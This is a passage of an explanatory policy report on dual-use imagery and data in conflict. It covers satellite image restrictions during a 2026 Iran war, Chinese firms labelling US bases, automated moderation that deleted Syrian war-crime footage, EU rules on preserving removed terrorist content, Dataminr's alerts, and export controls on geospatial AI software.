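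The July release did not end the restrictions for good. Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images, told customers on 6 October that it had been unable to deliver sharp images of certain zones over the previous six months, including a few in Europe and North America. Its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* said the zones had recently shrunk a lot. But on 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at the US government's request. It is unclear whether these limits were new or dated from the spring.

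Some European satellite images were also delayed. The EU's Copernicus programme normally publishes its Sentinel images for free within hours. On 13 July, EU ministers agreed to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours, after a US request in May, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The EU declared the decision void two weeks later. In October, the investigative group Bellingcat found that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March.

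In Agence France-Presse's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which areas they affected. Secrecy makes even a short delay more harmful, because a relief mapper waiting for an image can't tell whether it will arrive tomorrow or never.

### What reporters and aid groups lost

A longer delay would have held back evidence about the strike on the school in Minab. Planet's pictures helped reporters work out that a US missile had probably hit the school, while President Trump was denying it. The 96-hour delay began six days after the strike. If a 14-day delay had applied from the first day of the war, the earliest pictures would have come out in mid-March.

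Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that his team could still investigate but had to qualify its findings until it could see the site. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Iran had also cut off most internet access, so fewer photographs from the ground were reaching investigators.

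Some of the work that stopped had little to do with the war. Bellingcat, for example, had used Planet's daily images to follow ships that smuggle stolen grain and often fake their positions on public tracking systems.

Aid groups also complained that the limits made it harder for them to assess damage to civilian infrastructure, according to *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery*, a Ukrainian report. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video that says the needs of displaced people and the safety of their camps also became harder to assess. These harms are plausible, but there seems to be no published case of a relief operation that went wrong for lack of an image. Reporters, by contrast, told CJR about specific stories they had dropped.

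The blackout did not even keep the damage at US bases secret, because newsrooms found substitute images. Some bought them from the European firm Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. The Washington Post compared pictures that Iran had released of its own strikes with older Planet images and coarser European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

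### What Vantor did differently

Vantor, the other large American supplier, had restricted images of US bases for years. Its rules limit who may request new images or buy old ones of areas where allied forces are operating or that adversaries are attacking. The company told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it about the Iran war.

Vantor restricted imagery by customer and subject, while Planet mostly restricted it by date and area. Vantor told The Spokesman-Review that it would not delay the images it gives to journalists, but it never gives them pictures of US or allied forces. In practice, it released some images of the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, and soon stopped its occasional releases of images from the Gulf.

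Withholding imagery of only some places protects soldiers there and leaves other pictures available. But the public then sees mainly one side's losses, even though each picture is accurate. A relief agency could get Vantor's images of the damage it needed to see only if the company's rules allowed imagery of that place.

Other governments had made similar arrangements. In May 2024 Ukraine said it had agreed with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because Russia could use them. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University, told CJR that the main difference in 2026 was that the public knew.

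### What the blackout kept from Iran

CJR reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used images from any American supplier. Iran had its own satellite pictures, which were accurate enough for the Post to rely on, and news organisations reported that Russia was giving it targeting data and that Chinese firms were supplying images.

Planet's images may have been useful to Iran despite the absence of evidence. A government that knew of a leak might keep it secret, and some space specialists told Reuters that Iran could be getting commercial images through countries hostile to the United States. The Ukrainian website Hvylya also reported the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis's argument for a longer hold. A delay of a day or two suits a single exchange of fire, but Iran was launching wave after wave of missiles, so an image of one attack's results could help it plan the next.

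Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. He is probably right about parked aircraft and ships. Two weeks is less clearly enough for a damaged radar or fuel depot, which would still be there, but Iran could photograph those itself.

Lair guessed that the longer hold was due to embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Bill Greer, who co-founded a non-profit satellite project and worked for Vantor before it was renamed, suspected the same. The request is well documented, but there is little documentation of the motive behind it. Comparing how accurately Iran hit moving or newly arrived targets before and after 6 March would help show whether the limits worked, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

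The limits had obvious weaknesses. On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, citing The New York Times, reported that the House Intelligence Committee had requested a plan to regulate the whole American satellite image industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily supply images of the same places.

### MizarVision's labelled images of US bases

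Meanwhile, the Chinese company MizarVision was publishing the kind of detections that the American limits were meant to prevent. MizarVision is the trade name of Meentropy Technology, founded in Hangzhou in 2021. It holds a certificate that firms need to supply China's armed forces, though it isn't part of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*.

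MizarVision buys satellite images and uses its models to mark the aircraft, shelters, fuel stores and radars in them. In late February it posted labelled pictures on Weibo and X of F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel, and of tankers and early-warning planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. It also tracked the two US aircraft carriers in the region. A delay of days would have mattered because these planes and ships move.

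The source of MizarVision's images is unclear. Some appeared to be from Vantor and Airbus, and Chinese state media had earlier said the firm used Planet's. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said MizarVision was not a customer and that it had checked that none of its own pictures were used in the wartime posts. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, understood that the firm bought many images from China's own Jilin satellites. If so, American limits would have cut off little of its supply.

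The most serious allegation in IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* comes from ABC News, which reported on 5 April that officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's data to plan missile and drone strikes. The agency has not published the evidence. The Inquirer reported that other US officials and experts disagreed about how much of a threat such firms posed, and that some thought the companies were exaggerating what they could do.

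Iran attacked several bases that had appeared in the posts, including Al Udeid in Qatar. This is weak evidence that the posts helped Iran with targeting, because Iran has known about Al Udeid for decades and had already fired missiles at it in June 2025. Better evidence would be a strike on a newly arrived aircraft at the position shown in a recent post.

On 8 May the US government sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese firms, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang, which runs the Jilin satellites. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing US and allied sites in response to Iranian requests. It says only that MizarVision published open-source images "detailing U.S. military activity" during the war. CNN and The New York Times had also published images of US bases in March, so that description alone doesn't distinguish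 MizarVision from a news organization.

MizarVision responded by posting the sanctions notice next to job advertisements on Chinese social media. China's foreign ministry objected that the sanctions had no basis in international law. US sanctions mostly work by cutting a company off from American money and customers, and a firm that sells to Chinese buyers can operate without either.

### Six factors, applied to a damage map

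*When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026), written by a national security lawyer for the website Lawfare, proposes six factors for distinguishing MizarVision from a newspaper. It starts from the difference between evidence, which documents what has happened, and intelligence, which helps a warring party decide what to do next. One image can serve as either. The factors help apply existing law and do not create a new rule.

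Bellingcat's Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map makes a good test, because it has civilian aims but covers an active war. Bellingcat released it on 7 April, three days after Planet's indefinite hold began, as MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* describes. Anyone can open it in a web browser. It uses radar images from the EU's Sentinel-1 satellites and the method from *Open Access Battle Damage Detection*, which compares the radar signal from each spot before and after a date:

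t = (m₂ − m₁) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average signals before and after, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and s is how much the signal normally varies. A large t, positive or negative, suggests damage. Suppose there are 20 earlier images and a strike changes the signal by twice its normal variation. One later image gives t = 1.95, which could easily be chance. Four give t = 3.65, which is much stronger evidence. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and two together can do so every six, so a user who wants to be confident about one building has to wait roughly three to six weeks for four images.

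| Factor | MizarVision | Bellingcat's damage map |
|---|---|---|
| How closely is the provider tied to a state? | Reported partial state ownership, and a certificate to supply the army | An independent group, using free EU images |
| Is the product raw or processed? | Labels pick out aircraft and equipment | Processed, but it shows damage and not equipment |
| Is it general, or made for an active war? | Covers US forces during the war | Made for this war |
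| Does a warring party use it in operations? | US intelligence officials believe so | No known case |
| Does one side get special access? | No, the posts are public | No, the map is free to everyone |
| Does the provider know, or should it know, about military use? | Yes, since the reports in April | No reports, though it could foresee such use |

Villanueva gives the most weight to operational use, so Bellingcat's map counts as public transparency, although its processing and its focus on one war count against that. The map also covers the Gulf, so Iranian planners could use it to look for damage at US bases, much as the Post used European images to check Iran's claims. Its coarse pixels and the weeks-long delay before its best results limit what they would gain. If credible reports showed that Iran was using the map to choose targets, the answers on use and knowledge would both change.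 Bellingcat could then remove the areas around the bases and keep the rest.

The framework is hard to apply because its most important factor depends on facts a builder rarely sees. Intelligence agencies hold the evidence about operational use, and they may have their own reasons to want a map taken down. Villanueva also doesn't say how to weigh the factors when they conflict. A builder can directly control only how much it processes the images, how closely it ties the product to one war, and who gets access. Careful choices on those points also protect the builder's own systems, because Villanueva warns that ground stations and analysis platforms can become lawful targets once they contribute effectively to military action.

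### Sudan and Syria

In two earlier cases, people shared locations in order to protect civilians and then had to ask whether they had endangered someone.

The actor George Clooney and the Enough Project, an American campaign group, launched the Satellite Sentinel Project in December 2010, shortly before southern Sudan voted on independence. A commercial firm photographed troops and burned villages, and a team at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analysed the pictures. The project published the results, hoping to deter attacks. In July 2011 it reported evidence of mass graves in the town of Kadugli.

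In January 2012 the project published a report on Sudanese army positions and road building in South Kordofan state that it thought could help the army attack a rebel-held area. Within days, rebels in the same state captured 29 Chinese road workers. Nathaniel Raymond, who then ran the Harvard team, was among the staff who later asked publicly whether their report had contributed to the capture.

The report and the capture are well documented, but nobody has shown that the rebels read the report. They were fighting in the area and could have seen the road crews. Still, the project could have left out the road's location and kept the warning about troops. Delaying the report would not have helped, because civilians needed the warning before an attack.

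In Syria, the UN's humanitarian office collected the coordinates of hospitals, clinics and shelters from aid groups and passed them to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition so that their forces could avoid these places. In 2019 The New York Times compiled a list of 182 such sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April, all hospitals or clinics. Many Syrian health workers came to believe that the attackers were using the coordinates to find targets.

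In April 2020, the UN published a summary of findings from a board of inquiry set up by the Secretary-General. The board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had attacked several of the sites it examined, including health facilities and a school. The summary did not name Russia or establish that anyone had used the shared coordinates to choose a target.

Attackers therefore almost certainly hit places on the list, but it is only a suspicion that the list led them there. Syrian and Russian forces had bombed hospitals long before the aid groups shared many of these coordinates, and they also had drones and informants. The 27 damaged sites are 15% of the 182, but that figure means little without the rate for similar hospitals that stayed off the list. The suspicion is strongest for hospitals that had moved into caves or basements to hide, because they would have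 been harder to find without the list than a hospital on a main street.

None of the five controls would have solved this problem. Delay doesn't protect a building that can't move, and a pilot can't avoid a hospital if the coordinates show only its district. The information had to be exact, current and in the hands of the warring parties to protect anyone. The aid groups had no way to make those parties respect it. Russia left the arrangement in June 2020.

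## Deciding who receives a content classifier's flags

The aid groups in Syria could not control their hospital list once they had shared it. A social media company has more control, because the posts and its classifiers' flags stay on its own servers. It can decide who learns about each flag and what happens to the post.

When a classifier flags a video as "violent extremist content", the platform may delete it. A human rights archive may want a copy as evidence of a war crime. The police or an intelligence service may want to identify the person who posted it, and an army may want to know where it was filmed. In June 2015 Hawk Carlisle, a US Air Force general, said that airmen had located an ISIS headquarters from a fighter's social media post and that bombs destroyed the building within a day.

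These uses conflict more than the uses of a damage map do. A relief team and a strike planner can both read the same map, but when a platform deletes a video, the archive and the police lose it too.

### Trained classifiers and shared fingerprints

To train a classifier, a company collects many videos that it considers extremist, such as ISIS propaganda, and the model learns to tell them from other videos. The digital rights group EFF describes this in a joint publication with WITNESS and the Syrian Archive, two groups that work with video evidence. The model gives each new video a score, and the company sets the thresholds for deleting it or sending it to a person for review.

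The label depends on why someone posted the video, which the footage doesn't show. ISIS may post an execution video to win recruits, and an archive may post the same clip to document the killing. Titles, accounts and language give some clues, but they can mislead. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's rights agency (FRA), describes how Meta blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa during the violence of May 2021 because it resembled the name of a listed armed group. The block also hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

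Fingerprinting looks for copies of files that someone has already judged. Software reduces each file to a short code called a hash. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, gives each picture a code of 256 zeros and ones, and similar pictures get similar codes. A platform typically treats two pictures as the same if no more than 31 of the 256 digits differ. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128, so false matches are rare.

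Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in December 2016 to pool their hashes of terrorist content. The shared database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, and held more than 300,000 hashes by July 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*. When one member judges a file to be terrorist content, it can add the hash, and other members can then block the file before anyone sees it. The companies based the database's definition of terrorist content on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, but outsiders can't check which files the database covers.

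A match reliably shows that two files are the same, but it spreads any mistake in the original judgment. If one company wrongly lists a Syrian medic's video, every platform that trusts the database may block it. Each member can decide what to do about a match, but Human Rights Watch thought that small companies probably delete matches automatically because they have too few reviewers. FRA found that platforms generally remove matches automatically, including altered copies, while a person usually reviews what a classifier flags.

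Even a low error rate affects many people. Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda" in the first quarter of 2020. It restored about 222,000 pieces in that category, equal to 3.5% of the removals. Users had appealed only 22,900 of these. Counting only successful appeals would therefore have missed about nine-tenths of the errors Facebook acknowledged. People who film wars may be especially unlikely to appeal, because some have fled, are in prison or have died.

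### The lost footage from Syria

YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos in mid-2017. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), only 8% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism in early 2017 had fewer than 10 views, but afterwards more than half did. Fewer people saw the propaganda, as intended, but archives also had less time to save videos that YouTube deleted by mistake. Middle East Eye and Bellingcat lost videos that showed war crimes in Syria.

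Hadi al-Khatib co-founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to preserve evidence of crimes by all sides in the war. In 2017 he reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had shut some 180 channels since June, according to The New Arab. The archive helped restore about 20 of them, with some 400,000 videos, and YouTube was still deciding about another 150,000. Benton Institute's *Erasing History* says that some 900 channels disappeared within days. Someone may have confused the number of channels with the 900 groups and individuals al-Khatib reviewed, so 180 seems safer.

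ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* (2017) quotes a YouTube spokesperson who said "sometimes we make the wrong call" and promised to restore wrongly removed videos quickly. VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* reported that one of the missing channels belonged to the Violation Documentation Center, a respected monitoring group. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based mostly on videos on social media.

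The Syrian Archive measures losses by saving each video on its own servers and later checking whether the original is still online, Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, explained in 2021. Its parent organisation, Mnemonic, does the same for Yemen. These were the results in June 2020:

| Collection | Items saved | No longer online | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
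| Syria, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemen, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemen, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These counts include posts that users deleted themselves, so they overstate the number that platforms removed. But they leave out posts that a platform deleted before the archive could copy them, which happens more often as classifiers get faster. By 2021 almost a quarter of the Syrian collection was no longer on YouTube, even though the archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos.

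In April 2020, Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619, or 11%, no longer worked. The error messages rarely gave a reason, so the study can't show how many of the losses classifiers caused. But researchers had chosen each post to support a specific allegation, so the sample is a better measure of lost evidence than a random set of old links would be.

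Armed forces can lose evidence too. In 2015 the US-led coalition against ISIS posted a video of an air strike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, recognised his house and his brother's in the video. The strike had killed four members of his family. Journalists investigating the strike saved a copy before the coalition took the video down. Chris Woods, who founded the monitoring group Airwars, told Human Rights Watch that the coalition had once asked Airwars for a deleted ISIS video that showed civilian harm from a coalition strike.

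### Who can get a deleted video back

National police can usually get a deleted video with a warrant or court order, if the platform still has it. ICC and UN investigators can't compel a company to hand over a video, so the ICC sometimes asks a member country to get a court order. Archives and journalists can only ask the platform to put the video back online. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had given archives or journalists a deleted video without restoring it.

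Companies often cite the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' content. Facebook relied on it in August 2020 to oppose a request from Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide and wanted posts that Facebook had removed from Myanmar officials' accounts. Later that month, Facebook gave data it had preserved in 2018 to the UN's investigators for Myanmar. So the company could preserve evidence and share some of it lawfully, but it had a lot of control over who received it.

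Even the police need to know that a video existed before they can request it. One European officer told Human Rights Watch that when people have seen a video, other users almost always mention it, so he knows what to request. A video that a platform blocks at upload may leave no trace, which may end his investigation.

### The EU's rule on terrorist content

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* sets out who may use deleted material and for what. Since June 2022, national authorities have been able to order a platform to remove terrorist content throughout the EU within one hour. Its definition of terrorist content excludes material published for education, journalism, art or research. A platform that persistently misses the deadline can face fines of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

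Article 6 requires platforms to keep the removed content for six months, along with related data such as the identity of the person who posted it. They must keep it for two purposes:

- legal reviews of the removal and complaints about it
- the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of terrorist offences

Platforms must ensure that nobody uses the preserved material for any other purpose. The authorities can extend the six-month preservation period only for ongoing reviews of a removal, so police who need a video for longer must get their own copy before the period ends.

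Documenting war crimes is not one of the two purposes. A video of an ISIS execution might still help to prosecute a terrorist offence, but a video of a government air raid would be hard to fit under either purpose. An archive has no right to see either video. The six-month retention period is also short for war crimes investigations, which often begin years later.

The rule covers only content that platforms remove because of a removal order or under "specific measures", the extra steps a platform must take once an authority decides it is exposed to terrorist content. FRA found that platforms remove the vast majority of terrorist content under their own terms. Authorities also rely heavily on referrals, which point out a post and leave the decision to the platform. They sent almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026 but issued about 3,400 removal orders, according to The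 Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). If a platform deletes a post after a referral, Article 6 applies only if the deletion also counts as a specific measure.

Coverage may have grown since the end of 2024, when Ireland's media regulator decided that TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram were exposed to terrorist content. Specific measures against it became compulsory for them in 2025, but it is unclear how many of their deletions are covered.

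The regulation limits what authorities may do with the material but lets each country choose which kind of authority gets involved. FRA found that some countries had picked intelligence services, while others used the police, prosecutors or media regulators. Platforms must also tell the authorities promptly if they learn of terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life.

Europol, the EU's police agency, runs a system called PERCI that helps countries avoid removing content that another country is investigating. The regulation gives archives and war crimes investigators no similar right to ask for a delay.

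Use of removal orders and referrals has grown quickly. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) records at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023 and 14,615 referrals through PERCI in the second half of that year. Deletion has also become more automated. In the first half of 2025, online platforms reported more than 10 billion decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, mostly to remove or block content of all kinds, and more than half were fully automated. Moderation workers told FRA that companies were cutting their human review teams at the same time.

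It is harder to judge how well the preservation rule works. FRA interviewed 62 practitioners and experts, mostly about removals, and learned little about Article 6 because some of the most relevant platforms refused to take part. The Commission's evaluation was due in June 2024 but came out only in late November 2026. The law may change, since Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) treated the Commission's February plans as the start of a revision.

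### Dataminr and Twitter's ban on intelligence agencies

Twitter tried to restrict the use of its posts by type of customer. Dataminr, a New York company founded in 2009, analysed public tweets as people posted them. When a group of tweets suggested an explosion, a shooting or a flood, the software alerted clients, often before the news media reported the event. Twitter owned about 5% of Dataminr, gave it access to every public tweet and let it sell alerts based on them.

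The same alert could be useful to very different clients. A newsroom might send a reporter to an explosion, an aid organisation might warn its staff to stay away, and the police or an army might look for the people responsible.

In May 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had made Dataminr stop serving US intelligence agencies. The agencies had been using Dataminr's alerts in a trial arranged by In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund that works for the CIA and had invested in Dataminr. According to the newspaper, Twitter was worried about appearing too close to the intelligence services. Twitter pointed out that the agencies could still read public tweets like anyone else.

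Twitter could enforce the ban because it controlled the feed, but some customers were hard to categorize. The Department of Homeland Security kept its contract, even though it has an intelligence office. The Russian state broadcaster RT was a client, and Senator Tom Cotton complained at a hearing that June that RT could buy a service the CIA could not. In the autumn the FBI, which is both a police force and a member of the US intelligence community, bought access for 200 users.

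Twitter then looked more closely at what customers could do with the data. In October 2016 it cut off Geofeedia, another monitoring company, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that the firm had marketed its service to police as a way to monitor protests. In December Twitter told the ACLU that Dataminr had ended access to its monitoring tool for fusion centres, where US police and federal agencies share intelligence. Dataminr continued to sell government customers a narrower product, First Alert, which sends news of emergencies and other events.

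First Alert had both civilian and military users. The United Nations adopted it in 2019 to help its staff respond to crises, and in 2020 the US Air Force awarded Dataminr a contract worth more than $250 million. The 2016 ban therefore did not keep the alerts from the armed forces.

Police also kept receiving alerts about protests. The Intercept reported in July 2020 that Dataminr had told police about demonstrations over the killing of George Floyd. The Intercept later reported that the US Marshals had received similar alerts about abortion-rights protests, and in March 2025 it reported that the Los Angeles police had received them about protests over the war in Gaza. Dataminr said it supplied news and did not carry out surveillance, and in 2020 Twitter defended the service.

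A ban by type of customer couldn't solve this, because the same police force that needs to know about a shooting also watches marches. Limiting the product does more, since an officer who gets only alerts can't use them to search for an activist's old tweets. But traffic managers and riot police still learn the same thing from an alert that a crowd is gathering at a junction. Dataminr could withhold alerts about peaceful protests from police and keep sending them to newsrooms, and Twitter could have checked a sample to make sure. It is unclear how much the intelligence agencies lost in 2016, because they could still read tweets themselves or buy other monitoring services.

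### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Who gains most | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | People who post evidence | Reviewers lack time or don't know the language |
| Preservation before deletion | Investigators who start work years later | The copy leaks, or a government seizes it |
| Access by request | Users who know what to ask for | Nobody knows that the video existed |
| Audit logs | Anyone checking how others use the material | A recipient misuses the material after receiving it |

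Preservation should come first, because the other remedies can do little for a video that no longer exists. The United States already requires it for images of child sexual abuse. Platforms must report the images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit with special legal permission to hold them, and keep their own copy for a year, a period Congress extended in 2024. Human Rights Watch proposed a similar archive for possible evidence of serious international crimes. The archive would be independent of any government, have no automatic duty to alert the police, and admit approved researchers as well as investigators.

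Child abuse images are easier to handle because they are illegal in most countries regardless of why someone has them, so a fingerprint match is usually enough. With extremist content, the archive would have to judge context and decide what to keep. Tech Against Terrorism, a project launched by the UN Security Council, has planned an archive of verified terrorist content for platforms and researchers, partly to improve classifiers. That archive was not meant to store evidence for war crimes cases.

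An archive of war footage could also endanger the people in it. In August 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan, Human Rights Watch (2021) and three other groups asked platforms to preserve possible evidence of abuses while protecting vulnerable people connected with it. If the Taliban obtained such an archive, they could use it to find their opponents, much as attackers in Syria may have used the hospital list. The archive's operators could reduce the danger by blurring faces in shared copies and keeping the originals offline.

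Platforms already sort flagged posts into separate queues, largely by who flagged them. FRA found that flags from the authorities go to specialist teams, while classifier flags go to frontline moderators. Outsourced moderators may have only 10 to 20 seconds for each post and can pass on only a limited number of difficult cases. A platform could instead send likely war footage to reviewers who know the region and its dialects, and suspend deletion until they decide.

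Reviewing 5% of the posts that Facebook was removing as terrorist propaganda in early 2020, at ten minutes per post, would take 52,500 hours a quarter, or about 110 full-time reviewers. A company of Facebook's size could afford that many, but a small platform may have only one person who handles terrorist content along with other tasks. Small platforms could send doubtful cases to a shared team.

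Access by request would work better if investigators could ask for all the removed videos from a given town and week, without needing a link to each one. The platform could also release different parts of a record to different users. A historian may need only the video, its date and its location, while police with a court order may need the account details too. This would avoid giving every user the full record, but it wouldn't separate the uses completely, since two investigators told Human Rights Watch that data about the people who posted the content was vital to their cases.

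Audit logs should record who opened each item, when, for what purpose and on whose authority. The EU regulation already requires member states to count the authorities' requests for preserved content, but the count doesn't show whether the requests were proper. An independent auditor could check a sample of the log entries against the purposes in Article 6. The terms of access could require recipients to tell the auditor what they did with material that has left the platform.

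## Export controls, military exemptions and research review

The EU's rules on terrorist content limit what authorities may do with a deleted video. Laws on dual-use technology mostly apply earlier, when a company exports a product, launches a satellite or sells to an army. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with hardware in mind, and the laws fit perception models unevenly.

### The US rule on geospatial software

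In January 2020 the US government restricted exports of one kind of tool for building perception models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), required a licence for software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network on geospatial images and point clouds. (Such a network scans a picture with many small filters, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions in space.) The rule covered only software that did all four of these things:

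1. It gives users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative samples.
2. It makes the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the samples to detect the object.
4. It finds the object in images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the samples.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, whether the customer was an army or an aid agency. Officials decided applications case by case, and the only licence exception was for exports by or to US government agencies.

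Under this rule, a company could send a finished tank detector abroad without a licence, but not the program an analyst had used to make it. HASTE, the Microsoft lab's damage-mapping tool, probably wouldn't have needed a licence under the rule either. Its analysts mark positive and negative samples on a screen, as in the first condition, but its quick method then fits a logistic regression rather than the convolutional network the rule required. Its slower method does train a network for each scene, but the rule would have covered it only if it also standardised rotation and matched rotational patterns.

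The rule was written this precisely because a broader description would have caught ordinary mapping software. But the precision made it easy to avoid, perhaps by selling the labelling and the training as separate programs. The rule also dated quickly, because many newer backbones, including DINOv2, are transformers, a different kind of network.

The control was temporary from the start. The bureau put the software in a holding class for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. An item stays there for a year, and the bureau can renew the control twice if the government has proposed the same control to other countries. The government proposed this one to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little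 time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) therefore renewed the control in January 2021, and again a year later in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

A further extension would have required a formal finding by a senior Commerce Department official and a notice in the Federal Register. There seems to have been none. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the software, but gives 6 January 2023 as the date it drops to "EAR99", the class for items that export rules cover but the control list does not name. A private website's copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which the site checked in June 2026, gives the same date. So the control almost certainly lapsed after three years, although the entry could mislead an exporter who misses the date. EAR99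 items usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted buyer or a forbidden use.

There are no obvious published figures on how many licences exporters requested or officials refused, so it is hard to say whether the rule stopped anyone from obtaining what it controlled.

A later US rule, issued by the bureau in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule. Training the base OlmoEarth model took 2,989 hours on H100 chips. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that is at most about 10^22 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the limit. A threshold designed for large language models would miss almost every satellite model.

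### Why published models escape

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, US export rules do not apply to unclassified software once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance on an open website. The winning xView2 models, which the Defense Innovation Unit put online, are an example.

A builder who posts a model for everyone has no export duties, but a more careful one who checks each applicant and forbids them to pass the file on probably has not "published" it, and so remains an exporter who must check destinations and buyers. Releasing a model under a licence such as OlmoEarth's, which restricts military use but lets people share the weights, arguably still counts as publication, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

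The government could change this by adding certain model weights to the exceptions in the same section, which already keep some published encryption software under control, along with files that let a machine make a gun or its frame. Regulators would then have to describe the weights, which raises the same difficulty as the 2020 rule, and they could do little about copies already abroad.

### Control by end use in the EU

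The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) also has a long control list, but it adds controls that depend on what the buyer will do. Under Article 4, an exporter needs permission for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo
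- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission

An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require permission. Member states may also require permission when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists the states that do.

"Military end-use" has a narrow definition. It means building the item into goods on a country's military list, using it as equipment to develop, produce or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in a factory that makes them. A strike planner who runs a damage model on an office computer does none of these. The table applies the two systems to four exports, leaving aside sanctions and other rules that might forbid the sale.

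| Export | US rule, 2020 to 2023 | EU Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tool that meets all four US conditions, to an aid agency in Kenya | Licence needed | No permission needed |
| The same tool, to an army in a country without an arms embargo | Licence needed | No permission needed |
| Finished damage model, to an army under embargo that runs it on office computers | Not covered | Probably not covered |
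| The same model, to be built into that army's armed drones | Not covered | Permission needed if the authorities have told the exporter of this use |

The EU's approach avoids the restrictions that the American one placed on the aid agency. But it depends on someone knowing how the buyer plans to use the model, and a developer who posts weights online has no buyer to ask.

Article 5 deals separately with cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The test is whether the buyer may use them for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. Face recognition software can qualify in some circumstances, but a building-damage model cannot, even if an army uses it to plan an unlawful attack, because it doesn't watch people. A member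 state could close part of this gap under Article 9 by putting certain detectors on a national list for reasons of public security or human rights.

Exporters who need permission must name the end user and the end use, and keep records for five years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. When customers fine-tune a model within minutes, the declared end use may be out of date long before the five years are up.

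### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

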